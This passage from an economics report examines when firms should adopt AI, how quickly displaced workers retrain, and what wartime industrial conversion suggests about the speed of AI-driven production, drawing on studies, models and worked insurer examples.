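The case for waiting in this example depends on how the insurer can get the information it needs. It can wait to see whether AI models become more reliable, and it might learn something about the value of a redesign by watching a competitor. But another year of waiting will teach it very little about whether AI can handle the insurer's own policies and records, so it has to test that directly. A three-month pilot that cost $50,000 and answered the question would raise the value of the project to about $1.17 million, more than either waiting or acting immediately.

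When the benefit from AI is more uncertain, it generally pays a firm to wait for an even larger benefit before investing. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, gives a standard formula for this threshold when the benefit tends to grow but also fluctuates. With Tewari's discount rate of 10 per cent and expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year, a $1 million project with no uncertainty needs a yearly benefit of $100,000. If the benefit typically fluctuates by 20 per cent a year, the threshold rises to about $142,000, and at 40 per cent it rises to about $221,000. This uncertainty affects when a firm starts using existing AI, whereas the investor uncertainty in GATE affects how much AI capacity to build.

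### When the benefit depends on the model adopted

So far, waiting has made the redesign cheaper without changing what it achieves. A firm might also wait because a later redesign would achieve more. This reason is weaker if a firm that redesigns early can still benefit from later models.

Suppose the cost stays at $1 million, but the annual saving from the newest AI grows by 5 per cent a year. If the insurer's system improves along with the newest models, starting early forgoes none of that growth, and the insurer should act once it can save $100,000 a year. If the system never improves beyond the model it was built on, the insurer should wait until it can save $200,000 a year. In that second case, if the saving grows by 10 per cent a year or more, the formula implies that the insurer should never act, because a better model is always coming. This absurd result depends on assuming that progress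 never slows and that a firm can redesign only once.

Allowing a second redesign makes the choice more realistic. Suppose the process that saves $200,000 a year will be obsolete in five years, when the insurer will need a new one whatever it does now. Five years of savings are worth about $790,000 today, less than the $1 million cost, so the insurer should skip the first redesign. But if the first redesign leaves behind well-organized records and trained staff that halve the cost of the second, that reduction is worth about another $300,000 today, and acting now becomes slightly better.

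Economists have disagreed about how much the ability to switch repeatedly weakens the case for waiting. In *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998) studied a firm that is uncertain about when better technologies will arrive and how much better they will be. If the firm can switch only once, it should wait longer than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would suggest. If it can switch several times, they found, only the last switch calls for this extra caution, because the firm can still switch again after the earlier ones. According to Hoppe, Doraszelski later showed that the firm should require more than a simple profit before switching even when it can switch several times. On either account, the number of future chances to switch matters, and most insurers would expect to undertake more AI projects after this year's.

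### Deploying, piloting or waiting

In Tewari's main model, a firm can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. In the next period it sees how good the new AI is, and a firm that piloted or waited can then deploy or decline. A firm that deployed early gets only part of the improvement unless it pays for another redesign. The figures below are the value of each choice in the model's units, in which full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12.

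| Expected quality of the next AI (today's is 1) | Share of the improvement an early system gets | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | **0.12** | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | **0.36** | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | **0.73** | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | **0.95** | 0.73 | 0.16 |

When an early system gets only 20 per cent of the improvement, better prospects for AI turn full deployment from a loss into a small profit. But they raise the value of a pilot by much more, so deploying now becomes less attractive relative to a pilot. When the early system gets most of the improvement, deploying now is best whether or not AI's prospects improve.

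Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, calls these numbers illustrative, and they favour pilots. In the model, the firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment, for 6 per cent of the cost. If it learned only as much, the pilot's value in the first row would fall from 0.12 to about −0.04, and simply waiting would be best. A pilot is useful if the insurer learns which claims need a person or how to check the AI's work, because those lessons should still apply when the model changes. A demonstration built around one model's quirks would probably be of little use with the next model.

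The most important number here is the share of improvement that an early system gets, which can be well below 100 per cent even when the AI is rented. The supplier replaces the old model with a better one, and the insurer's software can often keep working unchanged, but the process around the model may not improve as much. In the earlier example of five claims steps, if AI's success rate at each step rises from 50 to 95 per cent, an insurer that keeps checking every step gets only a little over half of the time saving that a single final check would allow. To get the rest, it has to redesign the process again, although removing four checks should cost much less than the original project.

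### Rivals and learning by using

Waiting also costs more if rivals do not wait. At a progress rate of 40 per cent, the insurer's $200,000 saving is $300,000 too small to justify acting now. It should act anyway if each year of delay would lose it customers worth at least $300,000. The value of what its staff learn by using AI also counts towards that $300,000, unless they could learn it as cheaply from a pilot or by watching others.

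In theory, competition can greatly speed up adoption. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that when two identical firms each want to adopt first, neither can simply wait for the ideal date, because the other would gain by adopting slightly earlier. Each keeps moving its date ahead of the other's until being first is worth no more than being second. Hoppe cites evidence of such behaviour among American daily newspapers in the 1960s. A paper whose only competitor had closed was less likely to adopt a new kind of printing press.

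A firm may also wait because of its rivals. If one insurer's project would show everyone whether AI works on disputed house-fire claims, each insurer would prefer that another go first. In Hoppe's model, a small fall in the chance of success can lead firms that were racing to adopt first to try to outwait each other instead. She also reviews studies of new products, which found that later entrants did better on average and that almost half of the pioneers failed. Launching a product is riskier than reorganizing an office, so that failure rate probably overstates the risk to an insurer of going first.

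How rivals affect the decision to wait depends on what firms can copy from each other. An insurer can see that a competitor settles claims in an hour and may hire some of its staff, but it cannot easily copy the new process. This favours moving early when firms learn mostly by doing the work, and waiting when the main uncertainty is whether the technology works at all.

### Do firms actually wait for better AI?

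Older evidence shows that some firms have held back for this reason. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, studied printed circuit board manufacturers deciding whether to adopt a new way of mounting components. Uncertainty about further progress discouraged them from adopting the version then available. Firms with more skill and knowledge were also less likely to adopt early, as one would expect if they were better at judging what was coming and so had more to gain by waiting.

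There is little evidence on whether firms are waiting for better AI. No large survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask firms whether they have postponed an AI project because they expect a better model. Tewari cites a related working paper by Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, who found that firms whose staff do more work suited to generative AI cut their investment after the release of ChatGPT. They interpret this as waiting under uncertainty. But a fall in total investment does not show that firms postponed AI projects. Some may have cut back because they feared AI would reduce demand for what they sell, and interest rates were also rising at the time.

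Financial markets provide only indirect evidence. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, found that after ChatGPT's release, borrowing costs rose by about 0.08 percentage points more at firms with one standard deviation more exposure to generative AI. Share prices of highly exposed firms also rose. Gandhi and colleagues argue that these firms had gained an option to reorganize their workforces, with unknown costs and chances of success. The price changes suggest that investors saw this uncertainty, but they don't show that managers responded by waiting. The paper argues that firms are already using the option, and cites technology-sector layoffs, which rose from about 95,000 in 2024 to more than 170,000 in 2025, though not all of them were due to AI.

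Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, measured uncertainty by counting newspaper articles that discuss AI, the economy and risk together. Unexpected increases in this measure lowered share prices, hours worked and wages, with smaller and briefer effects on output. These results do not isolate AI projects. If firms had mainly responded by postponing automation, one might have expected them to rely more on their existing staff, not to cut their hours.

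Some firms are not waiting. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) found that growth in capital and research spending among American listed companies came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. The rest may be waiting for better models, but they may equally have found no good use for AI or lack the money. The largest companies' spending also includes data centres, which is weak evidence of when their customers will reorganize.

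Current patterns of use are just as ambiguous. A firm can cancel an AI subscription, so it has little reason to delay buying one, but it cannot recover the cost of a redesign. Firms that were waiting for better AI would therefore have many subscriptions and pilots but few redesigns, which is roughly what the European insurance survey found. However, a lack of know-how would produce the same pattern. Some of the American factory managers who named cost as an obstacle to AI may have been waiting for the cost to fall, while others may have rejected AI altogether.

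Balcer and Lippman's model suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. If firms are waiting for better AI, redesigns should become more common after a long gap without a major release and less common after the announcement of a big advance. If they lack know-how, such a gap should make little difference, and redesigns should increase as experienced staff and consultants become easier to find.

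## How fast workers can retrain and move to the remaining tasks

Once a firm hands tasks to AI, the people who did them can do other work, and much of the economic gain depends on how soon they start. The earlier claims office example, Davidson's model and GATE's default settings all assume that they start immediately. GATE's add-on assumes that they never do, and real workers fall somewhere in between.

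### If AI takes over half of all tasks

Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks overnight, and half the workforce had been doing them. Suppose also that the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and that AI can do its half in any quantity. Output then depends only on the tasks people still do. It doubles if every displaced worker moves to those tasks at once, and stays the same if nobody moves, however good the AI is.

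Now suppose that each year 20 per cent of those still displaced become productive in a remaining task. The labour available for these tasks then rises by

increase after *t* years = 1 − 0.8^*t*

Output is then 20 per cent higher after one year, 36 per cent higher after two and 49 per cent higher after three (or 45 per cent if the 20 per cent rate is continuous). After ten years it is 89 per cent higher. Slow retraining therefore keeps output far below its potential for years, but in this example output still grows by an average of 14 per cent a year over the first three.

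The limit is less strict if people can partly replace other output with more of what AI produces. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one half of the work can replace the other. The table shows how much total output rises if AI does twice as much of its half as people used to do.

| Elasticity of substitution | Nobody moves | After three years, with 20% moving each year | Everybody moves |
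|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0% | 49% | 100% |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 33% | 71% | 100% |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 46% | 73% | 100% |

More AI also raises output, but only up to a point. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI doubles output if no workers move to the remaining tasks and quadruples it if they all do, so without any movement the economy produces half of what it could.

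### Why computers took a generation

The 20 per cent is invented, and past rates have varied widely. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared how American men changed occupations after two waves of innovation, in manufacturing in the early 1900s and in information technology in the 1980s. They measured each occupation's exposure to the new technology through the industries that employed its workers, then tracked employment in census data for 40 years.

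Workers adjusted quickly after 1900. More exposed occupations were already growing faster by 1920, and men aged 30 or over contributed almost as much to that growth as younger men. By 1940, an occupation with one standard deviation more exposure had grown about 21 per cent more. After 1980, more exposed occupations showed no extra growth for two decades. By 2019 the difference was about 13 per cent, and it came almost entirely from men under 30.

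Pay in the computer-intensive occupations rose during the 1980s, long before employment did. This suggests that employers wanted more of these workers than they could find, since slow adoption of computers alone should have made both pay and employment rise slowly. The study is therefore good evidence that slow-moving labour can cause a delay separate from slow adoption by firms.

Adão and colleagues argue that the gap between the two periods arose because the new computer jobs had less in common with existing ones. They scored occupations by how much manual, routine and cognitive work they involved. The jobs that computers favoured were unlike most others, while a craftsman could adapt fairly easily to factory machinery. However, the scores are crude, and the study applies modern scores to the jobs of 1900. Adão and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that this difference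 in jobs explains the whole gap.

When experienced workers cannot move, the economy adjusts only as new workers replace them. In the study's model, one worker in 36 leaves the workforce each year, and people already working before 1980 could expect to miss about half of the adjustment to computers. If displaced workers in the half-and-half example never moved and only new entrants took up the remaining tasks, labour on those tasks would rise by 8 per cent in three years, and the shift would take 25 years to get halfway.

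In *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025), Adão and colleagues apply their findings to AI. They think people may be able to use language models with their existing skills, which would make adjustment faster than it was with computers, but that more advanced applications may require very specific skills. During partial automation, the skills needed to work with AI may matter less than how much the remaining tasks differ from the automated ones. A claims handler might learn to supervise AI within weeks, but would need years to become a nurse or an electrician.

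### What happened to the telephone operators

Telephone operators had much less time to adjust than most workers, because smaller cities usually switched to dial service all at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 2,846 American cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had begun switching by 1940. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

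Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to follow the existing operators from one census to the next, even if the women had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere and with similar women in other jobs. A decade later, the operators from cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and older women were especially likely to have left the workforce. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

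Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely as earlier cohorts to have a job, often as secretaries, typists or restaurant staff. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for the available workers.

This is encouraging evidence of how local economies cope with the loss of one occupation, but it is weaker evidence of how they would cope with AI taking over a large share of all work, because operators made up only about 2 per cent of employment among young women. The recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when fewer employers had reason to create new jobs. Because censuses are ten years apart, the study cannot show whether adjustment took one year or nine.

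### Does retraining help people move?

Training programmes might let experienced workers move to the remaining tasks, so that employers need not wait for a new generation. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied the main publicly funded job training programme in the United States, using records of more than 1.6 million periods of training from 2012 to 2023. They matched the trainees in 108,215 of these periods to similar people who had received only job-search help.

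Among people from occupations highly exposed to AI, such as customer service and office work, those who trained earned about $1,470 (14 per cent) more per quarter. People who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained less, about $1,040. In a later version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the quarterly gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations.

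The comparison was not randomized, so caseworkers may have sent the most promising people to training. The largest gains also came when employers were unusually short of staff, which might not be the case if AI displaced many people at once. For a growth forecast, the greater weakness is that the main sample includes only people with earnings both before and after training. It therefore shows the gains for trainees who found work, but not how many people can change occupation or how long they need.

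*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) finds less encouraging results in more than 23 million records from the same programme. Participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field, and some of the wage gains may have been a recovery from unusually low earnings. The two studies measure exposure differently, and both could be right if the few people who change occupation gain a lot. Training would then be worthwhile for those people but would do little to relieve a labour shortage in the remaining tasks.

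Many exposed workers seem able to cope with losing a job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million Americans in the most AI-exposed quarter of jobs have an above-average capacity to manage a change of job. But a manager who can get through a long job search would still have to learn a new trade to become a productive electrician.

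### Searching for a new occupation

In the Anthropic Institute's model of September 2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate how growth and unemployment change when displaced workers have to search for new occupations. They divide American workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 per cent of them, and all other occupations. In the model, AI takes over tasks only in the cognitive group, and employers in the other group need more people as the economy grows.

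Pay in cognitive occupations adjusts slowly, so firms lay off some of their staff. These people can apply for jobs in either group, but their search is less effective outside their own:

effective job-seekers for other occupations = unemployed people from those occupations + *μ* × unemployed cognitive workers

Korinek and colleagues estimate from American survey data that *μ* is normally 0.17, so six unemployed office workers count as about one experienced applicant. They assume lower values in the two scenarios with more AI. In the extreme scenario *μ* is 0.04, so it takes 25 unemployed office workers to equal one experienced applicant. They assume lower values partly because unemployed managers and professionals move to non-cognitive work only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for sales and office staff, and partly because many people would be searching at once.

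The scenarios run to the start of 2030:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labour tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
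| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | – | 0.4% higher | 0.3% lower | 11.5% lower |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | 1.1% higher | 5.9% higher | 33.6% higher |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed while the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Cognitive occupations lose more than a fifth of their jobs, and the figures imply that more than half of the displaced workers are still unemployed in 2030. Wages in other occupations are a third higher.

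If workers could move freely, the model's formula would put GDP in the extreme scenario about 44 per cent above the path without AI, instead of 32 per cent. Slow movement and slow wage changes reduce the gain by about a quarter, but growth is still far above normal.

Unemployment could be low even if few workers had moved. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 per cent, but almost all of them would stay in their old occupations and earn 42 per cent less than without AI. GDP would be 37 per cent higher than without AI, well short of 44 per cent.

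These results probably understate the cost of moving. The model counts the time workers spend searching for a job, but it assumes that a former office worker who finds one in another occupation immediately earns that occupation's full wage, so it omits the time needed to learn the new work. It also leaves out the fall in spending that mass unemployment could cause. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and they assume the amount of work done with AI in each.

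### Faster training, or no need for it

AI might shorten retraining. The customer-support assistant described earlier helped novices most, which suggests that AI can make up for some of the experience new workers lack. If 40 per cent of those still displaced became productive each year instead of 20 per cent, labour on the remaining tasks would be 78 per cent higher after three years instead of 49 per cent.

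But those novices were learning customer support, where an AI assistant can suggest the next sentence. The tasks that remain for people will tend to be those where AI is less useful. An AI tutor could explain anatomy at any hour to a former claims handler retraining as a nurse, but the trainee would also need a licence, practice with patients and supervisors with enough time to help. AI would probably shorten desk-based study much more than the rest of the training.

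A more fundamental reply is that retraining will not matter if AI soon takes over the remaining tasks too. If AI took over half of all tasks and then the other half two years later, the shortage of labour would hold back growth for only those two years. This argument is strong if one general system can learn most jobs, but firms would also have to put that system to use within the two years, and manufacturers would have to build robots for the physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

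Workers who expect AI to take over the remaining tasks could also be discouraged from retraining, even while people are still needed for those tasks. Suppose retraining costs a claims handler $40,000 in fees and lost pay, and then raises earnings by $12,000 a year, about the gain that Hyman and colleagues found for 2022–2024. Ignoring interest, the handler needs three years and four months in the new job to break even. A handler who expects AI to take that job within three years would therefore expect to lose money by retraining. Higher pay in the remaining jobs or public funding for training would make the risk more worthwhile.

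### Losing the jobs where experts learn

AI could also reduce the number of people able to do the remaining tasks. An insurer's staff learn to judge difficult claims by handling simple ones, so automating the simple claims removes a way of training experts.

Suppose an insurer has 20 senior assessors for disputed house fires. One retires each year, and a replacement needs five years of experience with simpler claims. If AI takes over the simple claims and the insurer stops hiring trainees, those already in training can fill the vacancies for five years. After that, the number of senior assessors falls by one a year, leaving 15 ten years after the last trainee joined. Once the insurer notices the shortage, it needs five years to train a replacement. Each insurer also has a reason to leave training to others, because a rival can hire away anyone it trains.

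The case of the telephone operators is only partial evidence on this risk. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the switch to dial may have closed off entry-level jobs to as many as 10 to 15 per cent of young women in the most affected cohorts. In an earlier summary, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (2021), they warn that losing such jobs may reduce young people's chances of advancement. Later cohorts found other work, but employment rates do not show whether they learned as much in it. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting pay in occupations exposed to AI as mixed.

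An insurer could keep some simple claims for trainees, though it would then save less from automation. This makes sense only if it expects to need senior assessors in five years. An insurer that expects AI to handle disputed fire claims by then will stop training people, and if AI improves more slowly than expected, it will be short of assessors for years.

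## What wartime industrial conversion shows about speed

In peacetime, firms mostly reorganize at their own pace, but between 1940 and 1944 the American government pushed manufacturers to change much faster and paid most of the bill. Within about three years they were building planes and ships in numbers that experts had thought impossible. Some AI forecasters conclude that a determined effort could shorten an industrial transition to a year or less. The wartime record partly supports that conclusion for factories that make a few standard products, but it is weak evidence about offices.

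### From the first orders to a bomber an hour

In May 1940, days after Germany invaded France, President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 military planes. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, reports that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. In 1944 alone, the aircraft industry built about twice that many.

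Shipbuilding began to expand at about the same time. In September 1940 a British delegation arrived with plans for a simple freighter and authority to order sixty of them, as Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade* recounts. The American version became the Liberty ship. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, according to Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*

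The first Liberty ships took about eight months each to build, while a typical one in 1943 took around six weeks. In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, largely for publicity. These times overstate the saving in work because they start when the keel is laid, and the yards built large sections elsewhere before moving them to the berth.

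Ford began building a bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. The government stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942, and the plant finished its first complete bomber that autumn. It did not reach a rate of one bomber an hour until 1944, about three years after construction began.

Measuring from February 1942, or from the attack on Pearl Harbor two months earlier, makes the conversion look faster than it was. By that February, Willow Run had been under construction for most of a year, and aircraft makers had been receiving larger orders since 1940.

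### Old factories and new ones

Willow Run, the best-known example of a car maker turning to weapons, was a new factory. Ford could reuse its managers, engineers and experience of mass production, but not an existing plant.

New factories and shipyards came into use quickly during the war. Ilzetzki found that aircraft factory floor space was typically in use about nine months after the money was spent, and the Richmond yard finished some ships before the yard itself was complete. In the West today, converting a plant is usually faster than building one. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months, while a new Western factory usually takes two years or more. In China, a new factory can take as little as six to nine months, so conversion saves little time there.

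Synthetic rubber was the hardest case because the industry had almost nothing to convert. By April 1942 Japan had cut off nearly all supplies of natural rubber, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. Building the synthetic industry took four years, even with heavy government funding.

Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew each year before and after a sudden rise in demand. Their figures are easier to picture as doubling times:

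doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly growth multiple)

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 37 months | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 30 months | 13 months |
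| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 times | Almost no growth | 5 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 times | Almost no growth | 16 months |

Some of these industries started from a very low level, which made it easier to double output quickly. Shell production is perhaps the closest example of what a peacetime economy could do under pressure, because governments wanted shells urgently but did not take control of the rest of industry. Shell output grew more slowly than output in any of the American wartime cases.

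### Why manufacturers could move so fast

Guaranteed orders were probably the most important condition. Car makers had used production lines for decades, but aircraft makers insisted that they could not work for something with hundreds of thousands of parts. Aircraft makers built planes almost by hand, to each customer's specifications. This made commercial sense in peacetime, because line production cost more for small, irregular orders.

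The orders of 1940 and 1941 made line production profitable for aircraft makers. The companies hired managers from the car industry and arranged their equipment so that parts moved from one operation to the next without doubling back, much as factories had done after they put a motor on each machine. The technique was decades old, but aircraft makers took perhaps two or three years to adopt it once it became profitable for them.

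Firms also had little reason to wait for better conditions. Most aircraft contracts reimbursed the maker's audited costs and added a fixed fee per plane, and the government financed many of the new factories. The insurer in the earlier example postponed a $1 million redesign because its cost was falling by 40 per cent a year. It would have gained nothing by waiting if someone else had agreed to refund the million. But such contracts also give firms little reason to avoid waste.

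The government also decided who received scarce materials. Steel, copper and aluminium went to weapons makers first, so a bomber plant did not have to outbid a refrigerator factory. Ending car production released materials, machines and workers all at once.

Millions of Americans were still out of work in 1940, so factories could at first hire from the unemployed, but the economy was close to full employment by the end of 1941. After that, much of the extra labour came from longer hours. In 1942 the average production worker at a typical aircraft plant worked nearly 50 hours a week, and the plant ran at up to 52 per cent of its round-the-clock capacity, compared with about 35 per cent in peacetime. Plants also struggled to keep workers, and at one point half of Willow Run's workforce was quitting each month.

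Finally, the military agreed to buy standard models. Separate centres modified the finished planes for particular uses, so factories did not have to interrupt production whenever a commander wanted a different radio. An insurer could copy this by using AI for standard claims and sending exceptions to another team, but it would have to decide for itself which claims were standard.

### Did the pressure make factories more productive?

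From early 1942, working hours and floor space at aircraft plants grew about 2.5-fold while the number of planes they built grew 3.5-fold, so output per unit of input rose by 35 to 40 per cent. The increase is far larger when output is measured by weight, because planes also became heavier.

Showing that demand caused the improvement is harder, because the military gave more orders to plants that were already doing well. Ilzetzki therefore looked at changes in orders caused by shifts in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers and fewer training aircraft, orders rose at bomber plants for reasons unrelated to how well each plant was run. He found that 1 per cent more demand raised a plant's TFP by about a third of a per cent within a year. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling a plant's orders would raise its TFP by about a quarter.

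The effect on TFP was about twice as large at plants already using their capacity most intensively. These plants were also more likely to adopt line production and passed more work to subcontractors. From 1943, capacity use fell even as output rose, which suggests that better methods were replacing longer hours.

This is good evidence that pressure can speed up learning once a factory has started production. It is weaker evidence about starting production, because the study leaves out production lines that made fewer than 100 planes or ran for less than six months, so it probably misses some failures.

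The Liberty ships are a less impressive example of learning than they once seemed. Thompson (2001) showed that estimates of how much the shipyards learned change after accounting for the equipment they added. Some of the productivity gain also came with a loss of quality. An earlier draft of that study, Thompson (1997), linked rising output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more capital per worker and to a higher risk of hull fractures that endangered the crew.

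In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945. By the end of the war it was nearly a fifth lower than in 1941. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field attributes the decline mainly to the sudden and temporary switch to different products.

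Ilzetzki and Field can both be right. Suppose a worker produces $100 of value a day making cars. In a new bomber plant, the same worker produces $50 a day at first and then improves by 35 per cent, to $67.50. The worker has learned quickly but still produces about a third less than before the switch. A study that begins once the plant is running measures the improvement but not the initial loss.

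Wartime output is hard to value because bombers have no ordinary market price, so the annual figures are uncertain. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because the economy was not fully at war in either year. TFP fell by 1.4 per cent a year over that period, which left it about 9 per cent lower. If wartime learning had been a lasting investment like those in the J-curve, we would expect productivity to have risen above its 1941 level by 1948. Field argues that it didn't because most of the learning concerned particular products, which factories soon stopped making.

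Some of the wartime investment remained useful in peacetime. Mason, in *Guns and Ice Cream*, points out that civilian output rose by a third in 1946, and argues that this was possible only because firms turned military plants to civilian use. This is evidence of a second fast conversion. It is consistent with Field, because an economy with more factories can produce more without using them more efficiently.

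### Training managers

Management training had a more durable benefit. Under the Training Within Industry programme, the government trained managers at firms involved in war production. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, followed all 11,575 firms that applied and found lasting improvements in the trained firms' performance and management practices, as well as benefits to their suppliers and customers.

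The gains arrived slowly. Sales at trained firms were 5.3 per cent higher after one year, 21.7 per cent after eight and 16 per cent after ten, according to a later comment that reproduced the study's main findings. Most of the benefit therefore came after the war, so the programme probably explains little of the speed of mobilization. Trained firms may also have taken some of the extra sales from rivals.

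The training stayed useful after much other learning had lost its value, perhaps because better ways of instructing staff and organizing work help a firm whatever it makes. Similarly, an insurer that trains its managers to redesign work could benefit through several generations of AI models, while instructions written around one model's weaknesses may soon be useless. But even under wartime pressure, good management took years to have its full effect.

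### The wartime comparison in AI forecasts

AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, uses wartime industrial conversion as a model for building robots. In one of its two endings, superintelligent AI directs the conversion of existing factories to robot production in 2028. The robots help build better factories, and production reaches a million robots a month by the end of the year. AI 2027 assumes that this conversion goes about five times faster than the wartime one, which it calls a reasonable guess but very uncertain.

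Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, uses the Willow Run plant to estimate how quickly AI could convert industry. Three years after the government's request, the plant was producing a bomber an hour, helped by nearly unlimited money, official support, talented managers and Ford's existing capacity. Alexander reasons that superintelligent AI would supply the talent and that investors and governments would probably supply the rest, so a conversion that took officials in the 1940s three years might take AI one. He says he is sceptical of this conclusion.

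Refitting factories as fast as the scenario assumes would be easier than supplying them with parts. The assumed speed, five times faster than Willow Run, would mean a refit in about seven months, and ordinary managers can already refit a car plant in six to ten. But a humanoid robot needs precise gears at its joints, and Denain and Rivière calculate that current world production of two types of these gears is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

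They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 if a huge surge in demand began at the end of 2027. In AI 2027, robot production reaches 12 million a year two years earlier. The comparison is inexact because AI 2027's figure includes several kinds of robot, and simpler ones are much easier to make. The world already produces about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners.

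Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the expansion, so superintelligent managers might do better. How much better depends on how fast they could expand the supply of gears and the machines that make them. The four years needed for synthetic rubber may be a better guide to that speed than Willow Run, where Ford could draw on existing suppliers and an existing bomber design.

Davidson and Rose Hadshar make a broader argument for rapid physical growth in *The Industrial Explosion*. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs self-replicating factories, and eventually manufactures with atomic precision. The war is most relevant to the first phase, when experienced managers would no longer be scarce. A wartime plant full of new recruits had only a few people who knew how to build a plane,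 whereas AI could instruct every worker at once. The later phases depend on machines that did not exist in the 1940s, so wartime growth rates neither support nor rule them out.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such an expansion. The war gives some reason to think so, since much of the speed of conversion came from the power to stop other production and redirect materials. But the United States was a democracy, and its government obtained that power because most people accepted the emergency.

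In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth will eventually happen, but the delay matters a great deal to anyone planning for a particular year. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, although today's economy would need several years for its first doubling. In an economy that doubles every year, a three-year delay reduces output at any given date to an eighth of what it would have been.

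At the sceptical end, a participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. That target is much larger than wartime planners had, and the forecast assumes no government command. Even so, wartime growth rates would allow a shorter period if sustained. Production that started at 100,000 robots a year and doubled every eight months would pass 100 million a year in under seven years, though no wartime industry had to keep up that pace for so long.

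### Where there is no single buyer

One to three years is a realistic range for converting physical production under government command. Refitting a suitable plant may take less than a year, but Willow Run took about 18 months to finish its first bomber and three years to reach full output. Waste, defects and lower productivity are also likely during the conversion.

Offices, hospitals and courts lack several of the conditions that made rapid wartime conversion possible. The government could order a number of bombers and count them as they arrived. Nobody can order fair insurance decisions this way, because an insurer answers to customers, shareholders, regulators and judges, who want different things and may not notice a bad decision for years. Similarly, a court that used AI to decide twice as many cases would not have improved if many more of its decisions were wrong.

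Mistakes are also easier to tolerate in wartime. A government might reasonably accept that some ships would crack if the alternative was too few ships. A hospital could hardly justify harming patients now for the sake of a better process next year, so it would have to test each change more carefully.

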